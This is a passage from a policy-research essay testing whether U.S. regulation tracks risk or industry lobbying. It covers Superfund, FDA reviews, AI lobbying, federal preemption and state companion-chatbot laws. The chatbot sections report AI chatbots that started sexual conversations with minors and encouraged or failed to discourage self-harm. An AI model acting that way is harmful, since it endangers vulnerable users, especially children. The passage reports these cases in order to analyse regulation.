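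Hamilton and Viscusi extended the work to 150 sites in a book, *Calculating Risks*. Gough's review of the book, *Superfund: The High Cost of Environmental Alarmism* (2000), reports that the EPA's own methods implied 731 cancer cases over 30 years if none of the sites were cleaned up. One site accounted for 652 of those cases, and only 10 of the 150 sites could expect even one. Hamilton and Viscusi argue that most sites did not justify the strictest clean-up, while the few dangerous ones often got too little attention, because political factors influenced the choice of targets more than actual risks did. Political factors need not mean industry power, so the findings are better evidence for the influence of politics in general than for that of concentrated interests.

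Cancer is also an incomplete measure of hazard. A critic in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* points out that the main danger at old mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean, is often nerve damage from lead. A site with no expected cancer cases could therefore still deserve a strict target. The sample also contains only sites the EPA had already decided to act on, out of more than 36,000 dumps on various lists, so it cannot be used to test whether risk influenced that choice.

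The FDA decides how quickly to review a new drug as well as whether to approve it. In a 2002 article, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared review times, adjusting for many clinical factors. The FDA finished sooner when the richest organisation representing patients with the disease had more money, and when the press covered the disease more. Review times also varied with the number of patient groups, but not linearly. Changes in the party or ideology of the president and of Congress made no detectable difference. He concluded that patient groups and the media influence the agency mainly by signalling which diseases people care about.

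This supports the modest version of the claim, since the groups influenced how soon a drug reached patients while the legal standard for approval stayed the same. Timing still matters, because a hurried review could miss a side effect. The pressure also came from patients, who shared the manufacturer's interest in quick approval.

Critics blamed fast drug approvals on a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees for reviews. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews took 3.3 months less for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than whether companies or taxpayers supplied it, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of staffing for industry influence.

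### Who changes a proposed rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. In the pesticide reviews, the EPA proposed 116 bans and adopted 96 after comments. It dropped all 24 bans it had proposed for four pesticides and 21 of the 65 for captan, a fungicide, but added 25 for two others. In a companion paper, Cropper, Evans and colleagues reason that such reversals should come from new information if the process works as intended. They could also come from political pressure, and well-funded groups often provide information and apply pressure in the same comment.

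In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules with the changes that followed. Agencies tended to move the final rule in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters.

Newer work suggests that comments have less influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) summarises a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that a rule is more likely to survive in court if the agency has a record of considering objections to it.

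Love's finding and the Yackees' can both be true. Suppose an agency cites 300 comments and changes the text in response to 100. Love's figure describes the 200 that changed nothing, while the Yackees' result concerns whose requests the agency followed in the other 100 cases, and businesses could have made most of those requests. Love's result does show that citations are a poor measure of influence, because a researcher who counted them would credit powerful groups with wins in cases they had lost.

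Comments also come only after officials have published a proposal. A company that persuades officials before then has no need to argue with the proposal, and comparing the draft with the final rule will not show its influence. Until 1985 the EPA did not have to disclose its meetings with interested parties during pesticide reviews.

### Evidence in comments on AI

Regulators who write rules on AI depend on companies for much of their technical knowledge, so some scholars worry about information capture, in which an industry gains control by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match or check. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea using comments from 40 federal dockets (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) about AI. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, mostly by dropping those shorter than two pages, and compared how many sources each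 kind of commenter cited in comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to businesses | Estimated sources in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Businesses cited mostly websites in their comments, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Information capture through comments would produce the opposite pattern. But trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may leave the detailed argument to the associations that represent them. Commenters of every kind also cited their own work, and 38 of them made 55 percent of these citations. Those 38 included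 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses.

A language model extracted the citations with precision and recall of roughly 80 to 90 percent, so small differences between groups deserve little weight. The study's larger limit is that it measures what commenters supplied, not what regulators did with it. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule. A company with easy access to officials may also see no reason to include many citations in its comments.

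Some channels of industry influence leave few documents, so researchers mostly rely on interviews to study them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in government, universities and think tanks in January and February 2024, before most American AI laws existed. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influenced which problems officials discussed. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control over the information officials receive in 9. Officials' deference to people with high status in the industry and the media each came up in 7.

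Most of these experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, while fewer worried about strict rules that keep out newcomers. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Most did not think that companies had already captured American policy. These are opinions, though, and the researchers contacted nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. They also showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some answers.

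In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) raises the opposite concern, that rules written for one technology tend to protect the largest companies. He argues that courts should apply general law instead. His evidence is historical and theoretical, from the printing press to elevators, and includes no data on lobbying. Both concerns may be justified, since a large developer could lobby in either direction.

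What companies want also depends on how far a law has progressed. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation, held a year before it proposed the AI Act. Businesses, non-profits, unions and research institutes all expressed concern about AI and supported some mandatory requirements. Businesses worried less than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry. This fits Callander's idea that an industry's resistance grows with its commercial success, although the gap may also be wider because people in those countries have seen more of AI's problems.

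Groups choose whether to respond to consultations, so the sample may not represent all the groups with a stake. A company also gives up nothing by supporting regulation in a questionnaire. When the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023, executives from about 150 companies signed an open letter asking for lighter rules.

### Callander's race in the United States

The United States is a good place to look for evidence of Callander's prediction that AI companies will become strong enough to block rules before lawmakers know which ones to make, because the industry has grown quickly there and has spent more on politics as it has grown. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023 and industry hired 85 percent of them. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying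 rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000.

Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours light national rules over separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

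Callander's theory treats the AI industry mostly as one interest, but this money went to both sides. The size of Anthropic's donation is consistent both with an attempt to burden weaker rivals, like the bootleggers in Yandle's story, as the industry's critics might see it, and with the sincere concern about safety that its admirers might see.

The industry's main goal in Washington has been preemption, in which a federal law blocks states from making their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

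President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". It also threatened to withhold broadband grants and other funds from states with AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Six months later, the White House had not indicated that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. It had again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, and leading members of both parties had harshly criticized a new bipartisan draft in the House.

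Despite the threat, state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and states led by both parties, including Idaho, Nebraska, Colorado and Oregon, passed limits on chatbots. The White House had said it would not target laws that protect children or consumers or prevent fraud, which spared many of these laws.

California and New York had already required the largest AI developers to write plans for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. An Illinois bill would also require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their plans. The bill passed almost unanimously, and in mid-June 2026 it was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision.

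Congress's record up to then partly fits the race. Congress had not adopted general rules for AI, as Callander would expect once the industry had grown strong. But it had not given the industry preemption either, and a 99 to 1 defeat is hard to reconcile with an industry that dominates the legislature. Congress passes few major laws on any subject, so its inaction may be weak evidence of AI companies' power.

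The number of state laws fits the race less well than their content does. The Associated Press reports that legislators had retreated from broader bills, such as those that would have held developers accountable for bias in their systems, after governors vetoed or derailed them as too hard on the industry. Narrower laws replaced them. If the governors were responding to the industry's political strength, companies failed to prevent regulation but did much to limit how strict it was, as the moderate version of the claim predicts. But a governor who sincerely thought the broad bills would do more harm than good would also have vetoed them.

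### Why spending and success are hard to connect

Comparing how much an industry spent with what it got is an unreliable way to measure the effect of lobbying, because companies choose where to spend. In the invented example below, an industry lobbies against 100 bills that have a good chance of passing and ignores 100 that have almost none.

| Invented bills | Would pass without lobbying | Pass in fact |
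|---|---|---|
| 100 bills the industry lobbies against | 60 | 40 |
| 100 bills the industry ignores | 10 | 10 |

A researcher can observe only the last column, in which the bills the industry fought passed four times as often as those it ignored. Lobbying would therefore appear useless or even harmful to the industry, even though it stopped 20 of the 60 bills that would otherwise have passed. The AI industry's spending rose as states considered more bills, so the same problem probably affects any simple comparison of AI lobbying with AI laws.

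Donations can also make a group look more influential than it is. A super PAC that wants a good record, or grateful friends in office, will support candidates who were likely to win anyway. Those candidates will often win, and many will vote its way because they already agreed with it. Growers' organisations present the same difficulty, because they made half of their comments during the two years when the EPA had a sympathetic administrator.

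Companies can also influence legislation without spending much. Legislators may drop a bill because a large employer might leave the state, or never think of drafting it because the industry has persuaded them that the problem is something else. Neither case leads to a vote, so studies that compare spending with recorded votes miss the agenda-setting that Wei's interviewees mentioned more than any other channel of influence.

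Researchers can isolate the effect of lobbying better when something changes a group's influence without changing the danger or the public's view of it. British unions' sponsorship of members of Parliament and the founding dates of professional associations both came close to meeting this condition. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI companies, whose money, products and unpopularity have all grown in the same few years.

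Legislators may have voted almost unanimously for the Illinois bill because the industry was too weak to stop them, or because the industry found the bill acceptable. The bill would have auditors check developers against plans the developers write themselves, so a company with a vague plan might find the audit easy to pass.

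## Counts of AI rules set against expert ratings and recorded incidents

Research on lobbying usually follows one decision or bill at a time, so it cannot show whether AI rules as a whole match the dangers of AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares how often federal documents on AI address each sector of the economy with experts' ratings of how vulnerable that sector is. The 684 documents include bills, statutes, regulations and executive orders whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

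### How the study scores attention and vulnerability

The documents come from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies. A language model graded how fully each one covered 14 economic sectors and 24 AI risks. Grade 1 meant no mention, grade 2 a few sentences at most, and grade 3 an explicit description of governance measures. The researchers chose the model after comparing several with human reviewers on only six documents, so small differences between counts deserve little weight.

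Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a sector or risk, and depth is the share of those documents graded 3 for covering it in detail. For example, 93 documents mention finance and insurance (14 percent breadth), and 36 of those cover it in detail (39 percent depth).

The vulnerability ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. They rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), but only for risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 experts rated each risk.

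Hung and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

gap = (rating − 1) / 4 − (documents that mention both the risk and the sector) / (documents that mention the risk)

Experts gave finance a 5 for fraud and scams, which is rescaled to 1.0. About 20 percent of the 160 documents on fraud also mention finance, so the gap is 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80. A sector with the same share and a rating of 3 would have a gap of 0.30. However, the paper's appendix swaps the definition of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons, so the 20 percent may describe documents on cyberattacks.

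The researchers scored each sector by squaring its 24 gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large gaps extra weight. Gaps of 0.1 and 0.9 produce a score of 0.64, while two gaps of 0.5 produce 0.5. Because squaring removes minus signs, a sector with far more attention than its rating implies would also get a high score.

Another version of the score includes depth by replacing the sector's share with the square root of share times depth, after raising depth slightly so that brief mentions still count. If 40 percent of the documents on fraud and finance were detailed, the adjusted depth would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Coverage would be √(0.20 × 0.46), or about 0.30, and the gap would be 0.70.

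A sector rated 5 has no gap only if every document on the risk mentions it. The gap scores therefore partly repeat the experts' ratings, and Hung and colleagues present them as a ranking of sectors, not an estimate of how much regulation is missing.

### Which sectors get the attention

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detail | Experts' vulnerability ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
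| National security | 415 | 68% | Among the highest |
| Public administration | 392 | 69% | Above 4 for only three risks |
| Information (software, media, telecoms) | 310 | 45% | Among the highest |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 39% | High |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 39% | 5 for 17 of the 24 risks |
| Accommodation, food and other services | 33 | 6% | Low |

Finance has the largest gap of any sector when the score uses breadth alone. It appears in under 30 percent of the documents on each of the seven broad groups of risks, so its gap on a risk rated 5 is typically above 0.7. When the score also includes depth, finance and health care have the largest gaps. Public administration has one of the smallest gaps on breadth because it appears in more than half of the documents on every group of risks, despite its moderate ratings. Dropping the welfare of AI systems, a risk that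 no document mentions, barely changes these results.

The ratings also have weaknesses. Some experts nominated themselves, 79 percent came from Europe or North America, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. But if the experts exaggerated every danger equally, the ranking of sectors would not change. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the survey and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues report that it did not influence the data or analysis.

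### Attention compared with burden

A high count does not mean strict rules. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from the annual defence authorization acts, which AGORA splits into separate documents. Emerging Technology Observatory counts another 37 from the fiscal year 2026 act alone. A section of an earlier act that orders a trial of AI for planning aerial refuelling counts as much as an executive order that covers the whole government. National security therefore leads the table partly because Congress attaches AI provisions to a bill it passes every year.

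Most of the 147 enactments commission studies, fund research, bring people together or call for more policy documents. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. A sector could appear in hundreds of such documents and still face no burden at any of the four levels, from disclosure to prohibition. MIT's *AI Governance Map* also cautions that the archive consists mostly of proposals. These impose no requirements unless they pass.

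Counts of AI rules can also understate regulation by missing general laws. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that AGORA leaves out laws that apply to AI without addressing it directly. It excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, but would include guidance on how the Act applies to discriminatory AI. Banks and hospitals already answer to specialised regulators, and some finance rules bind trading systems. Lawmakers may have written little about AI in these sectors because they saw less need for it. Hung and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that general rules fully cover problems such as automated decisions that nobody can explain.

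The counts also leave out state law, so the health care count does not include the Illinois ban on AI therapy, which imposes one of the heaviest burdens on any AI use in health care.

### What the gaps imply about interest groups

The study doesn't measure group power, so testing the interest group account requires outside evidence. Finance and information both have rich companies with long experience of lobbying, and experts rate both sectors as highly vulnerable, but information appears in more than three times as many documents as finance. Because the two sectors are similar in power and rated vulnerability, neither factor can explain such a large difference. Existing financial regulation is a more plausible explanation.

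It is also unclear what the interest group account should predict for finance. The ratings describe who would suffer from AI, and a bank that loses money to AI fraud is a victim. Organised victims should be good at winning protection, so finance's low count of rules would be surprising. But banks also use AI and might prefer no new rules, in which case the account predicts the low count. Because the account could fit either a high or a low count, finance's low count gives it little support.

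The survey's questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible are better suited to testing the interest group account. Experts rated AI users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for preventing harm. A few companies would therefore pay for many of the rules, and millions of people would benefit. Olson's reasoning predicts too little regulation in such cases. Saeri and colleagues point out that the public is also the most exposed to failures in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Governments regulate all three strictly, so concentrated costs and widespread benefits do not by themselves keep rules light.

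Comparing risks is more suggestive than comparing sectors. The table lists the five risks that experts rated most severe, with the counts from Hung and colleagues. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, assuming that governments and companies continue their present practices. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. The figures for weapons and cyberattacks depend on which of the appendix's two labels is right.

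| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | Documents that mention it | Documents with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

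The severity ratings are nearly identical, but the number of documents varies twelvefold. Only one document covers the concentration of power in detail, and the companies that would lose from rules on it are among the richest in the industry. This fits the interest group account, but it may simply be because competition law, which AGORA leaves out, already deals with concentrated markets. The experts gave their ratings at the end of the period, so lawmakers could not have followed them when writing most of these documents.

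### Court opinions compared with recorded incidents

Court decisions fill part of the gap because courts apply the general law that AGORA omits. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) examined 559 federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI was central to the dispute. In 217 of them, AI was only a tool of the litigation, as when someone filed a document written by a chatbot. The table compares the other 342 with the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI.

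| Type of harm | Share of recorded incidents | Share of the 342 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and unsafe behaviour of AI systems | 26% | No matching category |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 15% | 6% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 9% | No matching category |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 13% |
| Copyright, patents and trade secrets | 0.2% (closest category) | 39% |

The categories do not match exactly, but the differences for discrimination and intellectual property are too large for definitions alone to explain. Someone who owns a copyright or patent has a clear legal claim against a company that copies it, but someone treated unfairly by an algorithm often has to prove intent, which is hard when nobody outside the company can inspect the system. Other cases end before a judge considers the harm, because the user agreed to private arbitration or federal law shields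 platforms from liability for what others post.

Individuals were plaintiffs in 150 of the opinions and companies in 138. Of the company opinions, 59 percent concerned intellectual property, which looks like a concentrated interest getting more from the law than a diffuse one. But in 37 opinions individuals sued as a class, which spreads the cost of a case over many people who each lost too little to sue alone. Illinois also made privacy claims easier by letting people sue over the use of their facial geometry, so legislators can give a scattered group power that it could not have organised for itself.

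Yu and colleagues count written federal opinions, which leaves out settlements and state courts, where many injury claims begin. Their search also missed opinions that mention an "algorithm" but not "artificial intelligence". One litigant can account for several opinions, as Stephen Thaler did by repeatedly seeking legal recognition for AI inventors and authors.

### What incident databases count and miss

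The comparison with courts also depends on how well the incident database reflects real harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe the two best-known databases in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Volunteers submit news articles and other reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors accept any alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. It held 1,460 incidents when they wrote. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories automatically and held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm).

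Automated collection can inflate incident counts. A search of the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots contributed to self-harm in 2024 and 2025 returned 85 matches. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, four individual cases remained.

Undercounting is probably the larger problem. A harm must pass six steps to enter a database: someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the report has to reach the database and meet its definition of an incident. Suppose a shocking chatbot reply to an American user has a 90 percent chance of passing each step, and an unfair credit score in a poor country has a 50 percent chance. About 53 of every 100 chatbot cases would enter the database, but fewer than 2 of every 100 credit cases. If the two harms were equally common, the chatbot cases would appear in the database more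 than thirty times as often.

Victims with money, lawyers and access to the press are more likely both to get their harm into a database and to get a law passed. Rules would then match incident counts, and seem to follow risk, even if legislators responded only to organised groups. Databases that rely on news also record whatever the public is already paying attention to.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases of AI incidents into a set of 9,001 and matched 1,901 of them to the risk disclosures that companies must make to American investors. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the matched incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Securities law asks companies to disclose what matters to investors,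 so they have little reason to mention harms that cost them nothing.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often people used AI in situations where harm could occur, so it could not give a rate of harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with AI about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The AI encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 60 percent to 33 percent. A legislator who looked only at the totals would think that chatbots had become more dangerous, although conversations had become safer on average. The estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, which may hide worse results on services popular with teenagers.

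### What a better dataset would contain

Part of the improvement would be easy, because AGORA already records whether each document is proposed, enacted or defunct, and whether it mainly binds the government. A researcher could drop the failed bills and the instructions to agencies, then grade the remaining rules by burden. Existing law would be harder to add, because the researcher would have to decide which general statutes apply to each AI use and how heavily.

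A proper test would need a dataset with one row for each AI use in each state and year, including uses that no law addresses. Each row would record the strictest rule in force, the amount of use, the harm per unit of use, and the strength of the interest groups on each side before the rule existed. Researchers could measure that strength with the founding dates of associations, as the licensing research did, and with earlier lobbying budgets. Comparing states that adopt the same rule in different years would help to estimate the harm that would occur without it.

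Data on harm are harder to find than data on rules or expert ratings. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but the authorities need not publish the reports. California's reporting law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control at a handful of developers, and New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. Driverless vehicles are an exception, because American regulators require crash reports and companies publish the miles their vehicles have driven.

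## Case evidence: chatbots sold to consumers

The interest group account predicts that the law will require at most disclosure for consumer chatbots and will exempt the biggest products, while the public interest account predicts duties of conduct that are stricter when the users are children.

### From lawsuits to laws

Juliana Peralta of Colorado was 13 when she began talking to chatbots from Character.AI, a company whose users create AI characters and talk to them. She died by suicide in November 2023. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that, according to chat logs on her phone, the chatbots had started sexual conversations with her. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with another Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Character.AI settled with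 the Peralta and Setzer families in January 2026, and Raine's family is suing OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports that Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state lawsuit against Character.AI, also in January.

New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, followed in January 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. Maine, New Hampshire and Utah also passed narrower chatbot laws in 2025.

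By March 2026 legislators in 34 states had introduced 98 chatbot bills, 53 percent of them by Democrats and 46 percent by Republicans, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Eleven states had companion chatbot laws by June, and Hawaii became the twelfth in July. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* still counted twelve in late October. The Future of Privacy Forum counts 15 because it includes Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. California and New York each passed a second, stricter law in the autumn, which did not change the number of states.

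### What the laws require

| Level of burden | Requirement | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All twelve states |
| Duties of conduct | Detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services | All twelve states |
| Duties of conduct | Limit sexual content and emotional manipulation for minors | Ten states before New York's second law |
| Duties of conduct | Assess risks to children, limit their time, alert parents, pass an independent audit | California's second law |
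| Human sign-off or licence | None for companion chatbots | No state |
| Prohibition | Do not use any of twelve "unsafe" features with minors | New York's second law |
| Prohibition | Do not offer minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably have certain harmful interactions | Connecticut |

Even the lightest requirement, a periodic reminder to users, varies by state. MultiState reports that five states, including Colorado and New York, require a reminder every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Reminders cost a company almost nothing. Detecting and responding to a crisis costs more, especially in Oregon, where a company must draw on clinical expertise to decide what its chatbot does if a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving a hotline number.

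California's second law goes further than most. It requires companies to limit minors' time with chatbots and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The June version set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, which only a parent could change (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *Companion chatbots*). It also set penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Under those terms, a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million.

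New York's second law bars chatbots from claiming to be real people with emotions when they talk to minors, and from flattering minors or encouraging them to keep secrets. Fines can reach $25,000 per violation. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who doubts that companies can tell where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

Connecticut's prohibition could be the most burdensome of all. A general-purpose language model can produce almost any kind of text if a user tries hard enough, so its maker can rarely prove that it can't have a harmful conversation. If courts read "reasonably foreseeable" broadly, companies may have to keep minors off their chatbots altogether. The Connecticut law resembles the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025.

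These requirements go beyond disclosure and are strictest for children, so the interest group prediction now depends on which chatbots the laws leave out.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

Legislators have defined companion chatbots in several ways. California's SB 243 bases its definition on whether a system can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. New York's first law bases it on behaviour, such as remembering personal information and starting conversations about emotions. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, bases it on whether the company designed or marketed its product as a companion.

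The choice of test matters most for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people use for homework as well as comfort. A company could avoid the GUARD Act's test by marketing its assistant as a tool for work, but California's test would be harder to avoid. The California committee argues that ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's assistant, can be companion chatbots because they speak in the first person, use emotional language and can remember earlier chats.

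*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the definitions in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as the broadest. They cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it builds a relationship. But Transformer found in March that the Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska bills exempted chatbots built into another service.

Both descriptions can be right, because the definitions have two parts. The Colorado General Assembly's original bill defines a conversational AI service broadly and then lists the programs it excludes, starting with those meant mainly for developers or researchers. The official summary of the final act, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), keeps the broad first part. A lawyer who reads only that part will call the law broad, while a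 company will check whether its product is on the list of exemptions. The title of Fox and Shah (2026), *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, suggests that they expect the list to matter more.

The exemption for embedded chatbots seems to have narrowed in Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, drafted for a Senate committee, would exempt a feature inside another program only if the feature does not simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence, is not itself a conversational AI service, and is not part of a social media platform. The last condition would deny the exemption to Meta's chatbots on Facebook and Instagram. The second makes the exemption nearly circular, since the law doesn't cover features that aren't conversational AI services anyway. Legislators can change committee wording before a bill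 passes, so the amendment is better evidence of the direction of the bargaining than of the final text.

The table applies the definitions to four kinds of product. Courts have not yet settled these questions, so the entries are only likely readings.

| Product | California's SB 243 | Colorado's broad definition alone | Colorado's definition with the committee's exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| App for talking to AI characters | Covered | Covered | Covered |
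| General chatbot with its own app | Covered if it can meet social needs | Covered | Covered |
| Chatbot inside a social media app | Covered if it can meet social needs | Covered | Covered |
| Writing assistant inside an email program | Probably not covered | Arguable | Exempt unless it counts as a conversational service |

Other states may have kept wider exemptions. MultiState reports that most of the enacted laws exempt AI features embedded in video games or other software. NPR reports that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots. NPR's description probably fits some states much better than others. It is hard to apply to Colorado, where the definition covers a general chatbot with its own app.

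Every state except Hawaii also exempts chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes, according to Tobey and colleagues. Risk could explain these exemptions, because a teenager is unlikely to form a dangerous attachment to a chatbot that tracks parcels. The June version of California's second law also left out chatbots that an employer offers only to its staff, few of whom are children. But a shop's chatbot might answer a question about a refund and then talk about loneliness, and many bills do not say whether the company would then keep its exemption.

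Risk cannot so easily explain an exemption for embedded chatbots. If the same model gives a lonely 14-year-old the same replies in a separate app and inside a search page, the danger is about the same. An exemption based on where the chatbot appears resembles the old truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana, which depended on how many railroad stations a truck served. The exemption is therefore the best evidence in the chatbot laws that something other than risk influenced them.

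### Google's part in the bills

The six bills in Transformer's comparison closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but most added the exemption for embedded chatbots. Five of the six became law in some form.

| Bill | Exempted embedded chatbots in March 2026 | Google publicly supported it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2311 | Yes | Yes | Vetoed |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Yes | Not reported | Signed in May |
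| Georgia SB 540 | No | Not reported | Signed |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Yes | Not reported | Signed |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Yes | Yes | An act of the same name passed inside LB 525 |

Nebraska's chatbot bill had seemed likely to die in committee, but legislators put a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act into Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which also protects farmers' data. A senator had introduced that bill at the governor's request. BillSponsor's *Nebraska Legislature Bill 525* (2026) records that it passed 49 to 0.

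A Google representative suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing in March, but the final law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses. The embedded exemption probably disappeared with them. So Google's support for the bill did not guarantee that it would pass with the clauses Google might have wanted.

NPR reports that the technology industry had heavy input into many of the state bills. This is stronger evidence of influence than public support alone, but it does not show who wrote the exemption for embedded chatbots. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen any model bill. He said Google is consistent about what it wants when it works with legislators on particular provisions.

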